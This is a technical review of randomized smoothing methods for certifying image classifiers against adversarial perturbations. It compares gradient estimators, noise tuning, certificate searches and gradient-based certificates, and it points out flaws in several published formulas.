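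Only part of the gain over plain noisy training came from the soft radius. With the radius term switched off but 16 noisy copies still averaged, the network achieved about half of the gain, reaching 0.488. At σ = 0.5, the radius term accounted for most of the gain. The average radius was 0.491 for plain noisy training, 0.515 with averaging alone and 0.726 with the radius term added.

Zhai and colleagues also varied β and measured the average certified radius from hard votes.

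| β | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.719 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.703 |
| 8 | 0.541 | 0.713 |
| 16 | 0.556 | 0.712 |
| 32 | 0.549 | 0.705 |
| 64 | 0.517 | 0.579 |

They conclude that a larger β gives better results, and that training stays stable if the large β applies only to the radius term. The results partly support this. Some sharpening helped at both noise levels, but beyond that the differences were small, and β = 64 was clearly harmful at σ = 0.5. One would expect this pattern if bias dominates at low β and unstable gradients at high β.

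### Tuning the noise level for each input

The noise level σ can also be adjusted separately for each input. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, do this by gradient ascent on R with respect to σ. They write each noisy copy as x + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise, and backpropagate through soft votes to σ. They chose this pathwise estimate because the score-function estimate has high variance.

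That variance is large even though σ is a single parameter. With hard votes and a baseline, each draw contributes (I − p)(‖z‖² − d)/σ to the estimated slope of the vote share with respect to σ, where I is the decision indicator. Because ‖z‖² has variance 2d, the variance of the estimate grows with the dimension d. For a half-space on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.9 and 1,000 votes, the standard error is more than three times the true slope.

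Gradient ascent on the soft radius can keep raising the noise level σ even when the exact hard radius stays the same. For a flat boundary at distance t, the hard vote share is Φ(t/σ), so the exact hard radius is σ × t/σ = t for every σ. With a softmax ramp of width s, the soft radius is t·σ/√(σ² + s²), which rises with σ.

The flat boundary also shows one reason why tuning σ helps. With 100,000 votes, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. An input at distance 1 from the boundary therefore gets a radius of at most 0.46 at σ = 0.12, but about 0.99 at σ = 0.5. With more noise, a few votes go to another class, so the certified radius reflects the distance to the boundary rather than the 3.8σ limit. For curved boundaries, the exact radius also changes with σ, and too much noise can lower it or change the predicted label.

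Because σ is a single number, we can estimate the slope by comparing vote counts at two noise levels. In the half-space example, taking 500 votes at 10% above σ and 500 at 10% below gives a standard error about one-eighth that of the score-function estimate from 1,000 votes.

*Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization* (Kung and Chen, 2024) builds a search on this idea. A curve is strictly quasiconcave if it has no flat stretches and either has a single peak, only rises, or only falls. The sign of the slope then shows which side the peak is on. The method computes the radius slightly above and below the current σ, keeps the half of the search range that contains the peak, and repeats. It needs no backpropagation or soft votes. Six rounds of 1,000 forward passes add about 6% to the computation for a standard certificate.

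They tested the assumption at 20 noise levels per image. Between 90% and 98% of images passed, depending on the dataset and network, slightly below the "approximately 99%" in their text. Ordinary concavity, which they say Alfarra and colleagues' method assumes, held for at most 16% of images. The table gives the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 for networks trained at three noise levels.

| Method | Trained at 0.12 | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Seconds per image |
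| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed σ | 0.270 | 0.429 | 0.538 | 6.5 |
| Gradient ascent on soft votes | 0.310 | 0.448 | 0.540 | 7.4 |
| Grid of 24 noise levels | 0.378 | 0.492 | 0.633 | 155.8 |
| Quasiconcave search | 0.400 | 0.509 | 0.658 | 7.0 |

Kung and Chen attribute most of their gain to avoiding the limit on the radius. The comparison does not isolate the effect of soft votes, because the gradient method also used only one or eight noisy copies per step. They found that gradient values varied widely with so few copies, while the sign of the difference hardly changed above 500 copies. When combined with MACER, their search raised the average radius from 0.518 to 0.715 on a network trained at σ = 0.25.

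### When input-dependent noise is sound

The certificate at x holds only for a classifier that uses the same σ at every point within the certified radius. If the deployed system tunes σ separately for each input, a point within that radius may get a different noise level and a different label.

Alfarra and colleagues deal with this by storing every earlier input with its label and certified ball. A new input that falls inside a stored ball takes that ball's label, and the system shrinks new balls that would overlap with a stored ball of a different label. No such overlap occurred in their experiments, so the correction did not change their results. But the prediction for one input can now depend on which inputs came before it. Kung and Chen suggest using either the same memory or a constant σ in deployment.

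One could instead let σ vary smoothly with the input and prove a certificate for that. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that in high dimensions σ may then change only very slowly, because even a small change in σ noticeably changes the lengths of the noise vectors. On CIFAR-10 the length is about 55σ, with a standard deviation of 0.7σ, so raising σ by 5% moves the typical length by almost four standard deviations. A worst-case base classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise levels and give them different labels.

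*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids the problem by requiring σ to be constant within the certified ball but letting it vary elsewhere. One smoothed classifier, with its own fixed noise level, chooses σ from a short list of values. Inputs within its certified radius R_σ are guaranteed to get the same σ. A second smoothed classifier then uses that σ to label the input, with certified radius R_c. The final certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c, and its permitted error is the sum of the errors permitted for the two certificates.

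The predictor of σ does not need a gradient with respect to σ either. Sun and colleagues estimate each training image's radius at every listed noise level, using 100 noisy copies, and use the level with the largest radius as the training label. On CIFAR-10, the system certified a relative 15.6% more images than earlier input-dependent methods at a radius of 0.5, and 20% more at 0.75. It needs about 60% more computation per input than standard smoothing.

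## Searching nearby points for a larger certified radius

A certification search can also keep the noise level σ fixed and look for a nearby centre with a larger certified radius. Cullen and colleagues ran this kind of search with both gradient estimators, so their 2022 paper is the most direct comparison of the two on smoothed classifiers.

### One ball inside another

Suppose an input x₁ has a certified radius of 0.40, and a point x₂ at a distance of 0.05 has a certified radius of 0.48. Every point within 0.48 of x₂ has the same label. The nearest point to x₁ outside that ball lies on the side facing away from x₂, at a distance of 0.48 − 0.05 = 0.43, so x₁ now has a certified radius of 0.43. In general,

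r′ = r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖

The search for x₂ starts at x₁ and runs for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the program draws N noisy copies of the current point, counts the votes, computes a certified radius from confidence bounds and subtracts the point's distance from x₁. If the label is right and the result is the largest so far, the program keeps it. It then takes a step along the normalized estimate of the gradient of r′. The Barzilai–Borwein rule sets the step length from the latest changes in position and gradient. If the label is wrong, the step should go the opposite way, but this never happens in the printed pseudocode because the update line is inside the branch for a correct label. The pseudocode also takes the true label as an input, which a deployed system would have to replace with the predicted label.

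The gradient of r′ is ∇R at the current point minus the unit vector pointing away from x₁. With exact vote shares, ∇R has length at most 1, so no step away from x₁ can raise r′ above R(x₁). If the decision boundary is flat and the search has moved straight away from it, the two parts cancel and the true gradient of r′ is zero. Dividing the estimate by its length then gives a step in a random direction.

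This limit applies to one nearby ball at a time, so combining several centres could still help.

### Two balls on opposite sides

A third centre can cover the weak side of the ball around x₂. The point on that ball's surface nearest to x₁ lies directly opposite x₂, so Cullen and colleagues place x₃ on that side, on the line through x₂ and x₁. Let d₂ and d₃ be the distances of the two centres from x₁. If each ball covers the other's nearest surface point, the closest points to x₁ that remain uncovered are those where the two surfaces meet. Take x₁ as the origin, let y be one of these points, and let t be its coordinate in the direction of x₂. Then

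‖y‖² − 2t·d₂ + d₂² = r₂² and ‖y‖² + 2t·d₃ + d₃² = r₃²

Multiplying the first equation by d₃ and the second by d₂, then adding them, removes t and gives the certified radius:

r″ = √( [d₃(r₂² − d₂²) + d₂(r₃² − d₃²)] / (d₂ + d₃) )

With a flat boundary and exact vote shares, r″ equals R(x₁), which is already the true distance. With other boundary shapes, r″ can exceed R(x₁). Let σ = 1 and suppose the base classifier outputs B only in a slab that begins 2 units from x₁ and ends at 2.5, and A everywhere else. Then R(x₁) is 2.131. A centre one unit further from the slab has a radius of 3.057, and one a unit nearer has 1.329. Either ball alone gives x₁ a radius smaller than R(x₁), but together they give 2.135. This gain is tiny compared with the true distance, which is unlimited because B never wins the vote anywhere.

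Adding a fourth ball would help only if the new balls covered every point where the first two surfaces meet. Cullen and colleagues argue that the number of balls required grows exponentially with the dimension. As a guide, they use the kissing number, which is how many equal balls can touch a central one. It is 12 in three dimensions and 196,560 in 24.

### The edges of the pixel range

Scaled pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker can only use points inside the box these limits define. Suppose an input has two coordinates and the class boundary is flat, at height −0.1, just below the box. Let x₁ be at height 0.1 and x₂ directly above it at height 0.3, with exact radii of 0.2 and 0.4. The single-ball formula gives r′ = 0.2 because the nearest point outside the ball around x₂ is at height −0.1. But that point is not a valid input. The nearest valid points outside the ball are 0.28 from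 x₁, where the ball meets the bottom of the box, so the certified radius within the box rises to 0.28.

For each coordinate, the published formula takes the face of the box nearer to x₁, checks whether the ball around x₂ crosses it, and computes the distance from x₁ to the crossing. It returns the largest of these distances. It omits a necessary check that the nearest uncovered point lies outside the box. Suppose the class boundary is at height 0.55, with x₁ = (0.5, 0.75), x₂ = (0.5, 0.85) and r₂ = 0.30. The ball around x₂ crosses the top of the box, so the formula returns a radius of 0.36. But the label changes at a distance of only 0.20, below x₁ and inside the box.

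As printed, the formula can therefore certify a radius within which the label changes. The fix is to take the maximum only over faces that the nearest uncovered point lies beyond. The certificates that Cullen and colleagues report for their "Boundary" variant are valid only if their code makes this or an equivalent check.

The repaired formula gains very little on images because it uses one face at a time, and a typical step from x₁ to x₂ changes thousands of pixels by a small amount each. With r₂ = 0.6 and a step of length 0.1 spread evenly over 3,072 black pixels, a single face adds about 0.00001 to r′.

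Using all the faces together can gain much more. Suppose every pixel that differs between x₁ and x₂ is fully black or fully white in x₁. No valid change to x₁ can then move it directly away from x₂, and the law of cosines gives a certified radius of at least

√(r₂² − ‖x₂ − x₁‖²)

In the same example, this is 0.592, compared with r′ = 0.5. With a flat boundary, R(x₁) is also 0.5, so the gain does not depend on sampling error. Digits on a black background come closest to meeting the condition.

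*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares certificates by the volume they cover inside the unit cube, rather than by the distance to the nearest uncovered point. Measured by volume, a second ball helps whenever it covers any new part of the cube, even if r′ is smaller than R(x₁).

### The two estimators compared

Cullen and colleagues tested the search on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, whose images they reduced to 60 by 60 pixels. They trained ResNet-18 networks on noisy images and used 1,500 noisy copies per evaluation for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The "Full" version of the search uses Gumbel-softmax gradients, and the "Approximate" version uses the score-function estimator without a baseline.

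They report that at σ = 0.5, the method increased the certified radius by just over 5% on average and improved more than 80% of Tiny-ImageNet certificates. The median gain grew roughly in proportion to σ. On networks trained with MACER, the best variants certified about 4 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images at a given radius.

The choice of estimator made only a minor difference to certified accuracy, the fraction of images classified correctly with at least a given certified radius. Full had a clearly higher median percentage gain than Approximate on Tiny-ImageNet. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it was small at σ = 1 but not at σ = 0.5. Approximate gave consistently larger radii than the ordinary certificate only on MNIST.

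Cullen and colleagues suggest that the larger number of samples partly explains the smaller gap on MNIST. The input dimension probably matters more. With two classes, subtracting the runner-up's gradient acts like a baseline of one half. For a flat boundary and a vote share of 0.9, the expected cosine between the estimate of ∇R and the true gradient is then 0.44 on MNIST, 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on Tiny-ImageNet.

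Poor directions also explain why Approximate was sensitive to the initial step size. Full lost performance only with initial steps above 0.1, while Approximate lost performance above 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and at even smaller steps on Tiny-ImageNet. For a flat boundary, a first step of 0.1 with a cosine of 0.11 raises R by about 0.01, but 0.1 is subtracted for the distance moved. A perfectly aimed step raises R by the full 0.1, so there is no net loss. Cullen and colleagues used an initial step of 0.01 in all their experiments, which was already too long for Approximate on Tiny-ImageNet, where Full had its clearest lead.

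The table gives the average time per image in seconds, with 1,000 noisy copies per evaluation. An ordinary certificate took 0.08 seconds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.12 on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset | One ball, Approximate | One ball, Full | Ratio | Two balls, Approximate | Two balls, Full | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.66 | 2.17 | 3.3 | 2.94 | 3.97 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.7 | 3.83 | 4.62 | 1.2 |
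| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.13 | 2.87 | 2.5 | 5.61 | 7.95 | 1.4 |

Cullen and colleagues report that the score-function estimator cut the time for the one-ball search by a factor of more than 4, but these times give factors of 2.5 to 3.3. They were also surprised that the second ball increased the time for Approximate by a larger factor, and they suggest that its search space is harder to navigate. A simpler explanation is that both versions used automatic differentiation for the second ball, because the score-function gradients harmed the two-ball search. The second ball therefore added a similar number of seconds to each version, which is a larger multiple of Approximate's shorter first stage. This means the two-ball results do not isolate the effect of the estimator.

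### Which votes the Full search counts

Gumbel-softmax also changes the votes. In the published algorithm, the Full version adds 1 to the count for class j if the Gumbel-softmax of the logits "equals" j. Gumbel-softmax outputs a list of fractions, which cannot equal a class number, so the instruction can be read in two ways.

The program might count a whole vote for the class with the largest fraction. The confidence interval then applies, but the count has no useful gradient unless the program adds a straight-through estimator. Or the program might add up the fractions, which gives a differentiable total, but Cullen and colleagues use Goodman's confidence intervals, which are for counts of whole votes. The fractional total also depends on the temperature, which the algorithm doesn't give.

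Under either reading, the radius applies to a different classifier from the one that votes by argmax. Gumbel noise also tends to lower a confident winner's share, so Full may have been at a disadvantage unrelated to its gradients. A cleaner experiment would use each estimator only to propose centres and then count argmax votes at all of them.

Calculating Goodman's intervals was slow when many classes had almost no votes, sometimes taking more than 95% of the computing time. Cullen and colleagues therefore merged all classes with fewer than five votes into one class and counted it as having at least five votes. They report that this slightly reduced the radii. Since the same votes determine both the merging and the bounds, the stated confidence level would need a separate proof.

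### Where the extra radius comes from

Any valid gain from one nearby ball can recover only part of the certified radius lost to finite sampling at x₁. If 900 of 1,000 votes go to the winning class, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on its share is about 0.867. At σ = 0.5, that bound gives a certified radius of 0.557, which is 13% less than the 0.641 that an exact share of 0.9 would give.

Drawing more votes at x₁ recovers the same loss without a search. The next table assumes that the winner gets 90% of the votes and that every thousand votes take 0.12 seconds, as on Tiny-ImageNet.

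| Votes at x₁ | Lower bound on share | Certified radius | Time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.557 | 0.12 |
| 9,400 | 0.890 | 0.614 | 1.13 |
| 24,000 | 0.894 | 0.624 | 2.87 |
| Unlimited | 0.900 | 0.641 | |

The runs in the second and third rows take as long as the one-ball search with Approximate and Full. In this example the extra votes increase the radius by 10% and 12%, about twice the average gain that Cullen and colleagues report. They mention the computation the search requires as a limitation, but do not compare the search with using the same number of votes on x₁.

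Moving the centre does not reduce the sampling loss either. For a flat boundary, a point 0.1 further from the boundary has a vote share of 0.931. A typical batch of 1,000 votes there gives a radius of 0.648. Subtracting the 0.1 moved leaves 0.548, slightly less than the 0.557 from the same number of votes at x₁. The result is lower because the same error in the vote share has a greater effect on the radius when the share is closer to 1.

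The search probably found gains partly because it keeps the largest of several noisy results. The one-ball search with Approximate took eight to ten times as long as an ordinary certificate, which suggests up to about that many evaluations. Drawing nine separate batches of 1,000 votes at x₁ itself and keeping the largest radius would give about 0.594 on average. That is a gain of 7%, so selection alone could produce a gain of the reported size. Pooling the same 9,000 votes would give a larger radius, about 0.613.

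Keeping the best result also weakens the guarantee. If each of ten bounds has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 1%. The published algorithm doesn't correct for this. The simplest correction allows each bound a tenth of the permitted error, which lowers the radius in our example from 0.557 to 0.541. Sun and colleagues point out that this kind of correction remains valid when the errors are correlated, which matters in a search because the votes at one centre determine the next centre. The alternative, choosing a centre first and then certifying it once with fresh votes, needs no correction but removes the benefit of lucky draws.

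Later papers cite the search without examining how much it enlarges the certified radius. Sun and colleagues list it among alternative certification procedures but do not test it. *Position* (2025), a later paper by the same group, describes the best-performing certificates as using the ordinary formula for R with Goodman's bounds.

Combining vote shares before computing the radius can certify a larger radius than comparing separate balls. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) collects votes under several noise distributions and finds the worst base classifier that agrees with all of them. Fewer classifiers agree with all the vote shares than with any one of them, so the certified radius can grow without changing the smoothed classifier's predictions. In theory, a finite number of distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true distance. Delattre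 and colleagues instead use a known limit on how quickly the base classifier's soft scores can change, which also gives larger radii than the vote shares alone.

### Noise that leaves the box

The box limits where an attacker can move, but Gaussian noise regularly pushes pixels outside it. Clipping each noisy pixel back to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't affect the certificate, because the clipping is a fixed step that we can treat as part of the base classifier. The score-function estimator still works as long as it multiplies the votes by the original noise, not the clipped noise.

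If the program instead discards the noisy copies that fall outside the pixel box, it divides the votes for a class by the number of copies kept, which changes as the input moves. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the ordinary formula for R still holds if the kept region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The pixel box is convex, so the same Lipschitz limit applies to the new vote shares, and a single nearby ball still cannot improve on R(x₁).

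Because the noise is independent for each value, a program can generate noisy images that stay in range by drawing each value from a Gaussian truncated at 0 and 1. Drawing ordinary Gaussian noise and discarding the images that leave the range would be impractical. Starting from mid-grey with σ = 0.5, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image stays in range with probability 0.68, so the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 10⁵⁰⁹.

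This changes the score-function estimator, because the cut-off density has a normalising constant that depends on x. Differentiating the density's logarithm, as Khilji and colleagues do in their proofs, gives a score of (y − m)/σ², where m is the mean of the cut-off distribution. Using the usual (y − x)/σ² instead would bias the gradient for any pixel not exactly at mid-range.

Noise with a limited range is harder to handle if the range moves with the input. For example, Kou, Zheng and Wang (2022) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Under the Bounded Support Set* that certificates based on likelihood ratios do not cover uniform noise. When the centre of the noise shifts, some noisy inputs have positive density under one centre and zero density under the other. A Gaussian truncated at the fixed edges of the box avoids this because every centre can produce the same set of noisy images.

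When the kept region is not convex, the ordinary formula can give too large a radius. In one example from Khilji and colleagues, the input has a single coordinate, σ = 1, and a filter keeps a noisy copy only if the softmax probability of its label exceeds 0.9. This leaves two separate regions, below −1 and above 1. At x = −0.1, the winning label has 57.6% of the kept votes, which gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at zero, 0.1 away. They correct this by dividing each label's votes by the total number of draws, so that discarded copies count as votes for no class. In this example, the corrected radius is 0.1, which is the true distance.

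Khilji and colleagues found the same problem in AuditVotes, a released defence that filters votes by confidence. At a radius of 0.5, 60.1% of CIFAR-10 test images counted as certified under its formula. The corrected certificate for the same filtered classifier covered 32.0%, and ordinary smoothing without a filter covered 39.2%. Among 128 images selected without looking at the model's output, they confirmed 12 label changes inside the reported radius. A search for better centres would make such errors more harmful, because it favours points whose radii are overestimated.

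## Certificates that use the estimated gradient

The certificate can also use the gradient. The standard radius allows for the worst-case base classifier, a half-space, and the gradient can rule that classifier out. Two groups independently found the resulting certificate in 2020. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra et al.) calls it first-order because it uses the first derivative, while *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar et al.) calls it second-order because it uses a bound on how quickly the gradient can change.

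### The worst case with a known gradient

Let p be the vote share of the winning class A. The gradient of p reaches its largest possible length, φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, if and only if the region for A is a half-space.

To find the new worst case, suppose we move x by σr in some direction, and let s be the noise along that direction, in units of σ. The move multiplies the noise density at s by exp(rs − r²/2). A classifier loses the most votes for A if it outputs A where this factor is small. If we fix only the vote share, the worst-case classifier outputs A for every s below some cutoff, which is a half-space. If we also fix the slope, it outputs A for every s where the factor lies below a certain straight line. An exponential curve lies below a line on a single interval, so the worst-case region for A is now a slab, w₂ ≤ s ≤ w₁.

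The smallest radius is in the direction opposite to the gradient. There, the edges of the slab satisfy

Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p and φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ‖∇p‖

and the certified radius is σr, where r solves

Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = 1/2

Levine and colleagues give the gradient equation with the correct sign, but Mohapatra and colleagues print the opposite sign, which would put the slab's nearer edge on the wrong side of x. The slab is a possible classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from only the vote share and its gradient at x.

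The table gives the radius in units of σ when both quantities are known exactly.

| Vote share | Gradient unknown, or at its maximum | Gradient half its maximum | Gradient zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.253 | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| 0.8 | 0.842 | 1.012 | 1.268 |
| 0.9 | 1.282 | 1.429 | 1.644 |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 2.429 | 2.576 |

A zero gradient more than doubles the radius at a vote share of 0.6 but adds only 11% at 0.99. The gradient can be zero even if the votes against A don't surround x, because they can lie on two opposite sides of the slab, where their effects on the gradient cancel. Each side then holds half of the dissenting votes, so the nearer boundary is about where it would be for a half-space with a vote share of (1 + p)/2. Levine and colleagues call this arrangement a "sandwich" and describe the small gain as a fundamental negative result, because the bound is tight.

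Higher derivatives would improve the certificate further. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier at one point determine its vote shares everywhere. If they were known exactly, a certificate could cover every point where A keeps more than half the vote. However, a CIFAR-10 classifier already has about 4.7 million distinct second derivatives.

### Directions in which the gain is larger

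The new certified region is not a ball. It extends furthest in the direction of the gradient and least in the opposite direction. To find its extent in a direction v, of length 1, Mohapatra and colleagues solve three equations for the constants in a curve c(s) = c₀ + c₁s + c₂e^(rs):

∫ φ(s)Φ(c(s)) ds = p

∫ s·φ(s)Φ(c(s)) ds = σ v·∇p

∫ φ(s)φ(c(s)) ds = σ‖∇p − (v·∇p)v‖

The curve is the worst-case classifier's boundary, which now bends in the plane containing v and the gradient. The vote share at x + σrv is then at least ∫ φ(s − r)Φ(c(s)) ds.

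If the gradient has its maximum length, only one base classifier fits, and the certified region is the whole half-space. The Euclidean radius stays the same, because the ordinary certificate already gives the exact distance to a flat boundary, but the radius can be much larger under other measures of distance. One example is the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. If the boundary is a Euclidean distance of 0.5 away and the gradient is spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, an attacker needs a total change of about 28 to reach it, while the ordinary certificate guarantees only 0.5.

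An attacker who can change only the red channel of an image is similarly restricted, since most of the gradient may lie in the other two channels.

### What a certificate needs from an estimate

When the radius formula uses the estimated gradient, no later check catches an error in the estimate, whereas a search can test its candidates with fresh votes. If we underestimate the gradient's length, we certify too large a radius, so the certificate needs an upper bound on the length that holds with high probability. (Levine and colleagues write "lower bound" in their text, but their theorem gives an upper bound.) The gradient's direction, which is all a search needs, does not affect the Euclidean radius.

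For hard votes, the pathwise estimator cannot provide this bound because its sample gradients are all zero. It cannot provide the bound for soft votes either, because the low variance that makes it attractive for a search is typical but not guaranteed. Levine and colleagues give an example in which one component of the sample gradient equals 2N with probability 1/(2N) and zero otherwise. Its average is 1, but all N samples are zero about 61% of the time. Ruling this out requires a limit on how steep the network can be, and the provable limits for ordinary networks are enormous.

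The remaining option is the score-function estimator. Mohapatra and colleagues give figures of 10 billion noisy copies for CIFAR and nearly a trillion for ImageNet to estimate the full gradient vector. They do not state the accuracy these figures assume, and the figures seem pessimistic. With a baseline of one half, 10 billion copies for CIFAR would reduce the typical length of the error to about 0.0003/σ. Reducing it to a tenth of the steepest possible slope at a vote share of 0.9 would take about 2.5 million copies for CIFAR and 120 million for ImageNet, which is still far more than the 100,000 copies of a standard certificate.

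### Bounding the length without the vector

Estimating only the gradient's length takes much less computation. We can split the noisy copies into two independent halves, estimate the gradient from each, and take the dot product of the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so they cancel on average, and the expected dot product is the squared length of the true gradient. Squaring the length of a single estimate works less well because the error in every coordinate adds to the total.

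Levine and colleagues apply this idea to one pair of noisy copies at a time. They multiply the two votes by the dot product of the two noise vectors, then average over N/2 separate pairs. The number of samples needed still grows in proportion to d. Mohapatra and colleagues average each half of the copies first, so one dot product pairs every copy in one half with every copy in the other. This gives N²/4 pairs instead of N/2, and the number of samples needed grows only with √d.

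Their confidence bound rests on a sub-Gaussian argument. A random vector is sub-Gaussian with parameter k if, in every direction, its distribution has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance k, in a precise sense. For a noise vector ε and decision indicator I, let

z = ε(I − 1/2)

The vector z is the score-function contribution with a baseline of one half, before division by σ². It always equals plus or minus half the noise vector, so very large values are as rare as they are for the noise itself. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the difference between z and its mean, σ²∇p, is sub-Gaussian with parameter k ≈ 0.61σ². Averaging n copies divides k by n.

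Let X and Y be the averages of z over two halves of n copies each, and let α be the permitted error. With

t = (k/n)·√(√2·d·ln(2/α)) and h = √(k·ln(2/α)/(n(X·Y + t)))

the bound is

‖∇p‖ ≤ √(X·Y + t)·(h + √(1 + h²))/σ²

The term t accounts for the dot product of the two errors, and h accounts for the part of each error along the true gradient. One step in the proof omits a factor of 2, and correcting it makes t about 19% larger. The published bounds probably still hold, because the variance of z in any direction is at most σ²/4, well below k.

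For CIFAR-10, with 200,000 copies, a measured dot product of zero and half of a 0.1% error allowance, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.04/σ. The method of Levine and colleagues gives about 1.4/σ, which is useless because no vote share can have a slope above 0.40/σ. For ImageNet, with 1.25 million copies, the bound is also about 0.04/σ, whereas the error in a full gradient vector would typically have length 0.17/σ.

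Even a bound of 0.04/σ doesn't help with confident predictions, because the gradient already cannot be longer than 0.04/σ when the vote share is about 0.98 or more. Using 6.4 million copies for ImageNet would raise this threshold only to about 0.994.

Certificates for the other distance measures require different statistics. The ℓ1 certificate requires an upper bound on the largest single component of the gradient and a lower bound on the gradient's length. The number of samples needed to bound the largest component grows only with the logarithm of d. For the red channel, the program also estimates the part of the gradient in that channel. A certificate for the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any one pixel value, requires the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Estimating that sum takes a number of samples proportional to d, which is impractical for images.

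### Gains in the experiments

Using the sample sizes above, Mohapatra and colleagues tested their certificate on networks trained by Cohen and colleagues. The gain in Euclidean certified radius was marginal on both datasets, but the gains for the ℓ1 distance and for red-channel attacks were substantial. Classifiers smoothed with uniform noise still had better ℓ1 results, though their Euclidean certificates are poor. For the ℓ∞ distance on CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues found a small gain with 4 million copies per image.

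Most of the improvement was at small radii. They then calculated that larger samples on ImageNet, assuming the same observed votes, would extend the gains to larger radii, but not to the largest ones.

Levine and colleagues tested the gradient certificate on handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, because their estimator scales poorly with dimension. Even with 49 dimensions, they saw no significant gains below 10 million samples. With few samples, the certificate can be worse than the ordinary one, because the permitted error has to cover estimates of both the vote share and the gradient. Reducing the digits to ten dimensions gave a marginal gain at 1 million samples.

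The ordinary radius depends on only one rival class, the runner-up. When the certificate uses separate vote shares for several classes, a class with a smaller share but a larger gradient could catch up with the winner before the runner-up does. Levine and colleagues point out that one would therefore have to bound the gradients of all the rival classes.

### Dipole smoothing

Gaussian dipole smoothing, also from Levine and colleagues, avoids the dependence on dimension because it does not estimate the gradient. The program runs the base classifier on x + ε and x − ε, as in antithetic sampling, and records how often the two votes agree. The two noisy copies lie on opposite sides of x, so if both votes go against A, no move can bring x closer to both copies.

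Let C_S be the probability that both copies vote for A, and C_N the probability that x + ε does but x − ε does not. These add up to p. At a distance ρ from x, the vote share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(C_N) − ρ/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + C_S)/2) − ρ/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − C_S)/2) − ρ/σ)

The certified radius is the distance at which this reaches one half. Both probabilities are simple proportions, so ordinary confidence intervals apply, and these do not depend on d.

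For a half-space with p above one half, the two votes never both go against A, and the formula gives the ordinary radius. If the two votes always agree, it gives the same radius as a zero gradient. Real classifiers should fall between these cases. Suppose the dissenting votes are scattered so finely that the two votes in a pair are independent and the gradient is zero. At a vote share of 0.6, the dipole radius is then 0.307σ, compared with 0.253σ for the ordinary certificate and 0.680σ with the exact gradient. At 0.9, the dipole radius is only 2% larger than the ordinary one. Dipole smoothing can therefore miss most of the increase in radius that the exact gradient would give, but it needs only quantities that we can measure.

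Using the estimated gradient gave modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most clearly with 1 million samples per image. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 samples were enough for it to help at noise levels of 0.25 and above. Images with small certified radii gained the most. When every vote agreed, the radius fell slightly, from 1.91 to 1.89 at σ = 0.5, because 100,000 votes provide only 50,000 independent pairs and the permitted error has to cover two quantities.

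### Later alternatives to the gradient

Later work has mostly looked for more informative measurements. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider the Euclidean gains from using gradients small, given the very large samples required. They instead measure the vote share under a second noise distribution, such as the original noise restricted to short vectors. In the worst case, A loses the votes in a half-space near x, which contains both short and long noise vectors. If A wins every vote among the short vectors, this worst case is impossible.

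Under this condition, and with noise vectors whose lengths vary much more than those of Gaussian noise, Li and colleagues prove a radius of at least 0.02σ√d when the dimension d is sufficiently high. In practice, sampling error removes much of this growth with dimension. With networks trained on noisy images, the method raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified at a radius of 1.0 from 16.7% to 19.3% (σ = 0.5), and the share of handwritten digits certified at 2.0 from 25.5% to 34.1% (σ = 1). These figures cannot be compared directly with those for the gradient certificates because the noise is not Gaussian. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends the method to a wider family of noise distributions.

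Delattre and colleagues use a limit on the base classifier's steepness, which would also exclude the rare spikes that cause the pathwise estimator to fail. But they estimate this limit by gradient ascent, which can miss the steepest point, so they present the larger radii in their experiments as an approximation, not a guarantee. For one ResNet-110, gradient ascent found a local steepness of 19, while multiplying the limits for the separate layers gave a limit of 9.7 billion.

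*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) extends the gradient certificate beyond classification to networks that output a number, again using Stein's lemma for the gradient. Such outputs need not lie between 0 and 1, so the half-space limit on the slope no longer applies. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can provide another limit, since it bounds the gradient's length by the output's standard deviation divided by σ. For votes this limit would be looser, at 0.50/σ instead of 0.40/σ for an even split.

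## Attacks on smoothed classifiers with access to the model

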